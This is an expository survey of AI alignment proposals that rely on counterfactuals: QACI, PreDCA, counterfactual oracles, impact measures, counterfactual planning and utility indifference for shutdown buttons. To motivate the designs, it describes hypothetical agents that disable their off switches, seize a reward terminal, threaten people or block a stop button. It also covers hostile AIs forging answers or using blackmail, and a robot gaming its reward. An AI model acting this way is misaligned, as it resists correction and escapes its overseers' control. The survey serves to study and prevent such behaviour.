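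The score depends on how the random policies are drawn. If all sequences of actions are equally likely, a person's lifetime of actions could take more bits to specify than their brain. The highest score might then go to the useless goal of acting exactly as that brain would. Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. The first term is then at most about the number of bits needed to describe the brain, and the penalty for the goal cancels it.

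*The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a later version called Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. It identifies the user by how the user and the AI influence each other. For example, the AI might start up in a room with one person, who can read everything it writes while it watches them through a camera. No other agent would have such a short loop of influence with the AI. The AI serves the goals the user had before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

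All of this requires counterfactuals about programs other than the AI. To detect precursors, the AI has to work out whether its own program would have run if someone else's program had followed a different policy. Proof search was unreliable for such questions. The original bridge transform can only show that the AI's program *might* not have run, since it never establishes that a program isn't running. The conservative transform can establish this, but its conclusion may change under a more detailed description of the universe.

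The AI must also work out what the user would have done in situations that never arose. Infinitely many programs fit everything the user has done, but they predict different actions in these situations. PreDCA chooses the program with the highest agency score, which may not match a user who often acts out of habit or by mistake. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* treats people as having well-defined goals as a useful approximation, and leaves open how the method would work for real human brains.

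## Replacing a message inside a hypothesised universe

PreDCA tries to identify the user among all the programs that a universe runs. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, propose looking for a particular file on the user's computer, which is more concrete. Their alignment target, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), depends on what the user would have written if that file had contained a question. To define this, they need a way to find the file inside a model of the whole universe and replace its contents.

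### Asking a hypothetical person

Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" means specifying a way to work out a goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano (2012) made one version of this precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. We record what a person sees and does, and model the person as the simplest program that reproduces the record. We then imagine the model in an environment with enormous computing power, where it can think for as long as it needs. The AI adopts whatever values the model settles on.

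The AI would only have to make good guesses about the result without running any of this, much as we can guess what a friend would decide without simulating their brain. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

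Relying on the "simplest program" is a weak point because the shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, as Christiano (2011) had already warned in *Hazards for formal specifications*. A self-contained model of someone's brain might take a trillion bits, while the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe and directions for finding the person's keyboard might take only a million. The second description, run as a program, reproduces the person's recorded answers just as well, but it has no input for a new question. The simulated person types those answers because the simulated universe contains the questions they actually received.

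Christiano also warned that if someone with far more computing power is simulating the person, they can control the person's surroundings, and therefore the answers, without the person noticing. An agent who knows that others are trying to specify its behaviour might also shape that behaviour on purpose.

QACI accepts a program for the whole universe as the model of the person, and defines how to change one message inside it.

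### The stored file

Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a long random file, q, and the user looks at it. In a dialogue that explains the proposal, Leake suggests making the file several gigabytes long and giving the user about a week to respond. The file is noise, so the user has nothing to answer. If it had contained a question q′, the user would have spent the week working on an answer and saved it in another file. The first q′ is a fixed request such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros to the length of q.

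Two more files, μ₁ and μ₂, help pick out our world from all possible ones. People create μ₁ before q, and μ₂ after q but before the launch. According to Leake and Persson, the files could include a large part of the internet, a language model and the AI's own code.

A hypothesis α consists of a universe's starting state and its laws. Leake and Persson sketch these universes as runs of a quantum Turing machine, and give step n of a run a weight proportional to 1/(n+1)². If the weight halved at every step instead, a world as old as ours would have almost no weight. We can write Future(ω₁, ω₂) for the weight of world-state ω₂ among the futures of world-state ω₁.

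### Splitting a world-state in two

To find q in a world-state ω, we look for a pair of programs. The decoder f splits ω into a message and everything else, which we call τ. The encoder g combines a message with τ to make a world-state. The pair must satisfy two conditions:

f(ω) = (q, τ)

f(g(m, τ)) = (m, τ) for every message m of the same length as q.

The decoder finds the actual message, and if we insert any other message, it finds that message and the same τ. The counterfactual world-state for the question q′ is g(q′, τ). The decoder therefore supplies an abstraction map, and holding τ fixed selects one of the many low-level states that contain the new message.

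Many pairs satisfy these conditions. The weight that Leake and Persson give to each one is

Simplicity(f, g) · Weight(ω) · average over m of [SharedPast(ω, g(m, τ)) / Steps(m)].

The factors are as follows:

- **Simplicity** favours pairs with short descriptions. The suggested measure adds up 1/(2^ℓ · (n+1))² over all programs of length ℓ that produce the pair after n steps, so each extra bit divides the weight by four.
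- **Weight** is the weight of ω in the part of history we are searching, such as the futures of the state that contains μ₁. For each pair, only the state with the highest weight counts.
- **Steps** is the time that g takes to insert m plus the time that f takes to read it back.
- **SharedPast** measures how much history the original and edited states have in common.

The last of these is

SharedPast(ω, ω′) = Σ Future(α, p) · Future(p, ω) · Future(p, ω′), summed over world-states p.

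QACI has to locate several files, and some information helps locate all of them, such as how to read a laptop's memory from the state of its particles. The full definition lets the pairs share this information, so it counts against them only once.

### A universe with three bits

Suppose a world-state has only three bits. The first is the stored message, the second is what the screen shows, and the third is 1 if the user is at the desk. The actual state is 111, and we want to replace the message 1 with 0. Here are three pairs we could use.

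| Pair | What τ records | State after inserting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The screen bit and the user bit | 011 |
| Linked screen | Whether the screen matches the message, and the user bit | 001 |
| Linked user | The screen bit, and whether the user bit matches the message | 010 |

All three pairs find the original message before the edit and the new message after it. But the plain pair leaves the old message on the screen, so the user never sees the question. The linked-screen pair shows the user the new message, while the linked-user pair makes the user disappear from the desk.

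The plain pair is the simplest because it doesn't have to compare any bits, so the shared past has to favour the linked-screen pair. Suppose a coin flip has just set the message, and the computer has copied it to the screen. The state before the flip led to 111 or 001 with probability 1/2 each, and never to 011 or 010. If we count only that earlier state, the shared past of 111 with itself or with 001 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and its shared past with 011 or 010 is 0.

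The formula averages over all messages, including the original one. The linked-screen pair gets 1/4 for both messages, so its average is 1/4. The plain pair gets 1/4 for reinserting the original and 0 for the new message, so its average is 1/8. If the linked-screen pair takes three more bits to describe, its simplicity is 1/64 of the plain pair's. If we also ignore running times, the plain pair scores 32 times as high as the linked-screen pair.

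A longer message reverses this. If n coin flips set an n-bit message, the linked-screen pair gets credit for all 2ⁿ possible messages and the plain pair for only one. With 20 bits and the same difference in simplicity, the linked-screen pair is favoured by about 16,000 to 1. This is a good reason to use a very long file.

### An edit or another branch

The shared past can favour the right pair only if the edited state could have occurred. If the laws and the starting state determine the message, the universe normally never contains the edited state, as with automaton edits that conflict with the past. Every pair then gets credit only for reinserting the original message, so the plain pair scores highest because it is the simplest.

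Quantum randomness offers a solution. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. If the file came from a quantum random number generator, then for each question q′ there is a branch where the file contains q′. Inserting q′ would mean switching to that branch. This breaks no law, and the two branches share the same past until the generator ran.

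The definition of Future that Leake and Persson sketch in fact requires such a branch. It is

Future(ω₁, ω₂) ∝ Σ w(n₁) · w(n₂) · s(n₁, ω₁) · s(n₁+n₂, ω₂), summed over n₁ and n₂.

Here w(n) is the weight of step n, and s(n, ω) is the probability that the universe is in state ω n steps after it starts. If no branch contains the edited state, s(n₁, ω₁) is always 0, so there is no future after the edit in which to look for an answer.

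This formula also doesn't require that ω₂ developed out of ω₁. Any later state counts, even one in a different branch, so the search for an answer to q′ includes branches where nobody received q′. We could avoid both problems by running the laws forward from the edited state, as we do when we edit a cellular automaton. In her dialogue, Leake says she isn't very confident in this part of the mathematics and would like someone who knows more physics to examine it.

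### Finding the answer

The next step is to search the futures of g(q′, τ) for the user's answer. A short answer such as "yes" occurs by chance in countless places, and a decoder could also just print it without looking at the world. The user therefore signs the answer r by putting a long hash in front of it, which is a string computed from r and q′:

Sign(r, q′) = Hash(r, q′) followed by r.

The weight of r as an answer to q′ is then the total weight of the pairs that find Sign(r, q′) in those futures.

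Leake and Persson make the hash 2³¹ (about two billion) bits long, so a decoder that contained all these bits would be too long to have more than negligible weight. But a short decoder could calculate the hash, so the calculation has to be slow. Leake and Persson require a hash that takes longer to compute than a correct decoder can run, and that the AI can't compute by any trick, but that people can still compute outside the AI. For example, it might need a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to classical ones. They don't specify such a function, and it may be hard to find one, because a decoder that has to write out the rest of the universe as τ would run for much longer than any computer on Earth. The requirement seems feasible only if the decoder can leave most of the world-state untouched, or if the hash relies on something like quantum computation that the decoder can't do efficiently.

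The user's answer is a piece of mathematics, which can include further calls to QACI. This lets the user write notes for another counterfactual version of themselves, who has another week to continue the work. A long chain of calls gives them as much time as they need. They can also make several calls in parallel, in case an accident stops one version from finishing. An answer can even refer to the result of a calculation that no real computer could complete, because nobody has to carry it out.

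Eventually the user returns a function that gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI outputs one action that it expects to score highly, and then stops. Leake expects this action will be to build and launch a better AI.

This design partly answers the objection that, under indirect normativity, the AI might manipulate the hypothetical person into choosing an easy goal. In QACI, the first question is fixed, the definition takes no input from the AI, and the user's week comes before the launch.

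### Garbled worlds

An earlier version of the proposal, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warns that a decoder might return garbage for most counterfactual worlds and outweigh the ones that work. Leake calls such accidents "naive" mislocations and hopes they will cancel out when we average scores across all hypotheses.

Suppose 90% of the weight belongs to garbled worlds that score every action 0.5. The other 10% belongs to the real user, who gives a good action 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. The weighted averages are 0.54 and 0.46, so the good action still scores higher. But this works only because the garbled worlds give every action the same score. If their scores vary at random, an AI that searches a vast number of actions will find some that score highly by luck.

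QACI makes this problem worse by rescaling the weights of the scoring functions for each way of locating q so that they add up to 1. Leake does this so that a hypothesis doesn't lose weight just because the answer is hard to find. In the plain pair in the three-bit universe, however, the user never sees the question and so never answers it. If the search still finds any valid signed answer, by accident or because someone forged it, the rescaling gives that answer all of the pair's weight.

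### Decoy messages

Leake is more worried about "adversarial" mislocations, where someone deliberately plants a message for the search to find. For example, if anyone launches another AI during or after the user's counterfactual week, that AI could fill the space around itself with signed answers that serve its own goals.

The main defence against forged answers is to count only the state with the highest weight for each pair. This is meant to select the earliest answer, which is more likely to be the user's. But a state's weight also depends on its probability. Suppose the genuine answer appears after 1 step with probability 0.01, and a forged one after 5 steps with probability 0.5. Their weights are proportional to 0.01/4 = 0.0025 and 0.5/36 ≈ 0.014, so the rule selects the forged answer.

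The earlier version of QACI could find users anywhere in history, even after the AI's launch, and it suggested favouring those who came before the AI. The later version does this with the observation files. It searches for q in the futures of the state that contains μ₁, and it requires that

Future(ω_q, ω_μ₂) > Future(ω_μ₂, ω_q),

where ω_q and ω_μ₂ are the states that contain q and μ₂. This helps to rule out decoy questions from later periods, but it doesn't protect the answer from a hostile AI that someone launches during the counterfactual week. Leake lists that as an open problem.

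An alien civilisation could also forge q by filling a file with quantum coin flips, since in some branch the result would match q exactly. A match of n bits has probability 2^(−n). A longer file doesn't protect against this if q also came from quantum coin flips, because the branch where our own computer produced q has the same factor of 2^(−n), and the factors cancel. The observation files are supposed to tie q to our world, but Leake leaves open whether a superintelligence could forge those too.

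Forgers might also use threats. A forum post about the 2012 proposal, *an argument against indirect normativity*, reports that Christiano agreed that an objection of this general kind was serious, but it withholds the details. A reply explains that distant agents could use blackmail to take control of an AI that isn't designed to resist it. Leake and Persson suggest that QACI could combine the scores using a bargaining method called Rose, which is meant to make threats less effective, instead of averaging them.

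### Averaging hypotheses or choosing one

One critic of QACI proposed drawing a single hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and following only that hypothesis's scores. If hostile agents control 5% of the weight, the AI would then serve the user with 95% probability. Averaging the scores across hypotheses lets the AI take all its uncertainty into account, but guarantees the hostile agents some influence.

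That influence is limited because scores must lie between 0 and 1. If one action's average score across the other 95% of the weight is more than 0.05/0.95 (about 0.053) higher than another's, the hostile agents can't reverse the preference. This is reassuring when there are only a few possible actions, but a huge set will probably include some that the user rates almost as highly as the best one and that also suit the hostile agents. Drawing one hypothesis avoids this kind of compromise but gives the hostile agents a 5% chance of controlling the decision entirely.

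The same critic pointed out a logical problem with answers that call QACI. Suppose a question allows only "yes" or "no", and the user's answer is "the opposite of whatever QACI returns for this question". No result is consistent with that answer. Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that the problem is general, since a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. The language that users write in must therefore be weaker than the one that defines QACI. One remedy is a hierarchy of versions of QACI, where each can call only those below it. Someone would then have to choose in advance which level the user works in.

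### Where the proposal stands

QACI is a mathematical specification, not a working system. Leake and Persson believe it has most of the critical details, but some parts, including the hash and the AI itself, are only placeholders. Nobody can compute the definition exactly, because it involves a sum over all possible programs. QACI needs an AI that makes good guesses about an uncomputable quantity and cares about nothing else. People would also have to isolate this AI so that it could affect the world only through its one action. A reader of Leake's dialogue objects that such an AI might have to be strongly superintelligent before it was useful at all, and that a safer plan would let people increase its abilities gradually.

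*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* expresses optimism about the guessing because even a human can make some helpful guesses about which actions the process would favour. This is plausible if most of the weight belongs to the real user, since we can often predict roughly what a sensible person would say. It's much less plausible that people can make helpful guesses about how much weight belongs to forgers in other branches and other universes, because they have almost no evidence about this.

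*The QACI alignment plan table of contents* collects the posts about the proposal, which Orthogonal has published mainly on its own website. Leake's list of open problems includes finding errors in the mathematics, improving how messages are located, and extending the scheme to an AI that acts more than once. A planned second version would drop the random file and identify the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI, much as Kosoy's later version of PreDCA does. The definition would no longer need to distinguish a random file from possible forgeries, but it would still have to specify how to give the user a different question.

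## Other alignment proposals that depend on counterfactuals

QACI depends on what a person would have written if a file had contained something else. Other alignment proposals depend on what would have happened if nobody had read the AI's answer, if the AI had done nothing, or if nobody had pressed its off switch. Many of them assume a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. Such a model has no causal graph of the things inside a state, but the agent's actions are inputs to it, as they are in AIXI.

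### An oracle whose answers nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, for example by predicting a company's success and so attracting investors. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits until the true value F is known and then scores the answer o. The reward is

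I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², for which the best answer is the expected value of F. The oracle therefore does best by giving the expected value of F *given an erasure*. Without an erasure, it gets 0 and shuts down before anyone reads the answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating the reader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public sees a prediction, the company's profit is 0.7 times what it would otherwise have been, plus 0.6 times the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions would predict 10.5, because the profit would then be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the profit if the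 public did not see the prediction, and its error in erasure cases fell to zero.

This design needs no causal graph. The oracle only conditions on the erasure, and because erasures are random, they carry no information about the companies. However, people must sometimes go without an answer, and what happens next must then reveal the correct one. If we ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test it after an erasure. People also mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, or the first oracle will predict what happens when they read the second one's answer.

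A language model trained only to predict text has no such random event to condition on. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking one for text from a world without other powerful AI systems, so that no such system could have written the text. But the paper points out that we can condition only on observations, not on facts about the world. For example, a prompt might report that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This makes other powerful AI systems less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it also changes the rest of the world that the model describes.

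### The world in which the AI did nothing

Impact measures penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. They measure the change against a baseline, usually what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define this baseline by conditioning. The AI maximises u − μR, where u measures success at the task, μ sets the weight of the penalty, and

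R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|.

X is the event that the AI turns on, and V ranges over the possible values of a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Any world model that gives the probability of V conditional on X and conditional on not-X will do. The second probability makes sense only if the AI might stay off, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the signal that starts it through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. They acknowledge that a counterfactual might be better than a conditional probability, and that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again.

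Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead assume that the agent has a "no-op" action, which has the same effect as being switched off for one step. The penalty is proportional to

d(s, s′) = (1/n) Σ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0), summed over all n states x.

Here, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and Reach(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 20 states, and breaking a vase makes 3 of them unreachable. If those 3 would have been fully reachable from the baseline state, the penalty is 3/20 = 0.15.

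Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds:

- **The starting state:** The agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible.
- **Inaction from the start:** The agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it would break, as it would have if the agent had done nothing.
- **Stepwise inaction:** This baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent pays for each change only once. It avoided both problems.

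Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Its penalty is proportional to

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|, summed over a set of auxiliary reward functions,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s. The auxiliary functions needn't resemble what people want. In one grid world, five random ones were enough to prevent the side effect.

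Comparing single steps can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 for every step the agent is running, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If we compare disabling the switch with being shut down, the penalty is 250. Turner and colleagues address this by using a model to simulate several further steps of inaction.

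The penalty covers increases in attainable utility as well as decreases, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can achieve. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes, so it no longer penalises the gain from avoiding shutdown.

### One inaction baseline, three penalties

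Even in a simple program, "if the AI had done nothing" can mean three things. Suppose a program simulates an AI that pumps 10 units of water an hour out of a reservoir for three hours. The reservoir starts with 100 units. If there is a storm, the power fails, so the pump is idle for all three hours, and rain adds 20 units. The pump is never idle otherwise. Today is dry, so the level falls to 70. The penalty is the difference between 70 and the level in the baseline.

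| How we make the AI idle | What happens in the baseline | Final level | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the pump being idle | A storm cuts the power and adds rain | 120 | 50 |
| Edit the pump to be idle in the first hour only | The AI pumps for the other two hours | 80 | 10 |
| Clamp the pump idle for three hours | The day is dry and nobody pumps | 100 | 30 |

Conditioning penalises the AI for the lack of rain as well as for the water it removed. The one-time edit counts only the first hour of pumping. If the AI always pumped until the level reached 70, it would make up for the lost hour and this penalty would be 0. The clamp gives the most natural answer here, which is 30. Evaluating each hour separately also gives 30, provided we hold the pump idle afterward in both of the runs we compare, because each hour then adds 10.

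If an independent random signal had determined whether the AI ran, conditioning on a blocked signal would also have given 100 on a dry day. But in ordinary records of this reservoir, the pump was idle only during storms, so a network trained on them would predict rain when conditioned on an idle pump.

Clamping can also set a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such baselines for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another option, proposed by Kosoy, in which the agent can hand over to a human at any step and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so.

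Krakovna and colleagues computed the results of inaction with a perfect simulator, which is rarely available outside toy worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by comparing overseers' scores for each action with their scores for a cautious baseline action.

We can also look for side effects without a counterfactual. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checks the record of each run for changes that the user didn't authorise. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and 38.8% of the runs where the request was ambiguous. This method works well when someone can specify in advance which changes are allowed, but it doesn't measure the consequences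 of an authorised action.

### A planning world drawn by hand

Designers can also build the counterfactual into the agent's planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes agents that plan with a deliberately inaccurate model, called the planning world. The agent works out the best action in the planning world and then takes the same action in the real one. Holtman uses causal diagrams to specify how an agent should plan rather than to describe how the world works.

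In one example, people can correct an agent's reward function through an input terminal. The current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that always returns 10^10000. Let iₜ be the reward function on the terminal at time t, and xₜ the state of everything else. With an ordinary planning world, the reward at each step is

iₜ(xₜ, xₜ₊₁),

so the agent takes over the terminal. Holtman redraws the diagram so that the reward is

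i₀(xₜ, xₜ₊₁),

where i₀ is the function on the terminal now. Changing the terminal then has no effect on future rewards in the planning world, so the agent makes paperclips. If people change the function in the real world, the agent's next planning world starts from the new one.

Holtman's stop button works similarly. The button does nothing in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button. But it may have an indirect reason. It might plan to threaten people into helping it make paperclips, and expect the threats to work better if it first blocks access to the button. It might also build a second agent that doesn't stop when someone presses the button.

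Holtman also designs a counterfactual oracle that doesn't need real erasures. In its planning world, the screen is always blank, and the oracle gives the answer that best predicts what happens there. The drawback is that the oracle must predict people's response to a blank screen without any observations of that response.

In all these designs, the designers draw the diagram and a machine-learning system supplies the function that predicts the next state. This function can be almost a black box, as long as the diagram has separate nodes for the action and the terminal's signal. If the function works with a readable list of physical objects, the designers can make more detailed edits, such as adding a barrier around the agent's computer in the planning world.

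### Indifference to shutdown

Utility indifference changes an agent's goals so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event. The version in Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, assumes a set of complete possible worlds with probabilities. Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement that can set off explosives and destroy the AI. We group together all worlds with the same history up to X. In each group, we adjust the utility u(w) of every world w in which X happens:

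v(w) = u(w) − U₁ + U₀,

where U₁ is the group's average utility if X happens and U₀ is its average if X doesn't. If these averages are 2 and 8, every world in which X happens gains 6. The groups keep the past fixed, and a genuinely random event ensures that both outcomes are possible. If the AI knew that X was certain to happen, calculating U₀ would mean dividing zero by zero.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is N, the normal goal, if nobody has pressed the button. If someone has, its utility is S + f(a), where S rewards shutting down and

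f(a) = E[N | not pressed; a] − E[S | pressed; a].

The agent shuts down if it sees that someone has pressed the button. Until then, it chooses the action a that maximizes E[N | not pressed; a], so it won't give up any of this expected value to change the probability of a press.

But this formula conditions on the button not being pressed, which can give the agent a reason to press it. Suppose N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. Now suppose it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula assigns building the arm an expected utility of 10.

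Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. If we intervene to keep the button unpressed, the coin is still fair, and building the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. To calculate this, the world model has to represent that the coin affects the button and not the reverse. It isn't enough to represent that the coin always lands heads when the button is unpressed.

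This change doesn't fix another problem that Soares and colleagues identify. The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up even a little utility to make the machines it builds respond to a shutdown command. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference works under several conditions, including that the agent can still obey a shutdown command no matter what it did earlier. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the agent into subagents, each of which counterfactually assumes a different outcome for the button, so one of them plans for the case where someone presses it.

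### Harm, deception and agency

Counterfactuals can also define what an AI system should avoid. In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default action in a structural causal model. The harm in a particular case is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility),

given everything we know about the case. Benefits to some people therefore don't cancel out harm to others. The definition can also be restricted to particular causal paths, for example to separate an action's direct harm from the harm it does through an intermediate variable.

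Applying this definition requires knowing more than the effects of interventions. In both the "no effect" and "opposite effects" models of a treatment, half of all patients recover if everyone is treated, and half recover if no one is. Suppose recovery is worth 1 and death 0, and the default is not to treat. In the "no effect" model, treating everyone does no harm, because the patients who die would have died anyway. In the "opposite effects" model, the half who die would all have recovered without the treatment, so the average harm is 0.5. No trial can distinguish the models, so we can't determine how harmful the treatment is even from perfect predictions of trial results.

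Whether an outcome counts as harm also depends on the default it is compared with. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses an expert working alone as the default, so a support system can do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead adds a default utility to the causal model as a standard for judging outcomes.

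Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define intention and deception in structural causal games, which are causal models that include agents' decisions. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the definitions with a game between S, who is usually strong but sometimes weak, and T, who can attack. S always defends to look strong, and T attacks only if S retreats. If we fixed T's choice to "don't attack", S would switch to an honest policy of retreating when weak. S's reason for always defending is therefore to prevent an attack, which means S intends to prevent it. The paper defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver doesn't believe. The definitions let us infer beliefs and intentions from behaviour, without access to an agent's internal states.

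The same approach can define agents. *Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, treats agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose we secretly turn a heater into a cooler. A simple thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, but a controller that learns from the room's temperature will stop. Kenton and colleagues present algorithms that find the causal graph from experiments and then identify the agents in it. Someone must still supply the variables and be able to intervene on them. PreDCA, by contrast, scores a program's policy against random ones.

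Both tests are ambiguous for a language model with fixed weights. To find out what the model would do if T never attacked, we could state in the prompt that T never attacks, or retrain the model in a game where T never attacks. A model might ignore the prompt but adapt when retrained.

### Who supplies the causal model

One reply to all these difficulties is that designers can write the causal model themselves. This is convincing when the counterfactual concerns something they built, such as a screen, a terminal or a random erasure, because they know how it works and because a planning world can be useful without being accurate.

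The reply is weaker when the AI learns the rest of its model. Holtman describes a learned function that predicts the next state perfectly on all past data but ignores the action we give it. Instead, it uses a model of the agent's own computer to predict what the agent will do. This works on past data because the computer chose every recorded action. But if we ask about a different action, the function's prediction doesn't change, even though the designers drew an arrow from the action to the next state. Holtman expects a preference for simpler functions, along with some random actions in the training data, to prevent this in most cases.

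Random actions don't help if two models agree about the results of every action. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to people who have wristbands. Because the robot earns a reward for serving them, it gives everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore base the reward on whether the visitor *would* have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. If the probability of this is p, serving a drink earns 2p − 1. They note that the definition depends on the particular world model.

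Suppose two-thirds of the visitors who look like adults are adults. In one model, a visitor's age is fixed on arrival. In another, only their appearance is fixed on arrival, and their age is drawn at random when someone checks their ID. The two models predict the same observations for every sequence of actions. Now suppose a visitor who looks like an adult fails an ID check. In the model with fixed ages, p is 0, so the robot loses 1 by serving them a drink. In the other model, we rerun the evening from the visitor's arrival and draw their age again, so p is 2/3 and the robot gains 1/3 by serving them. The robot then serves a drink to someone it knows is underage. Designers who write the model by hand can choose the one with fixed ages, but a robot that learns its model from observations could learn either one.
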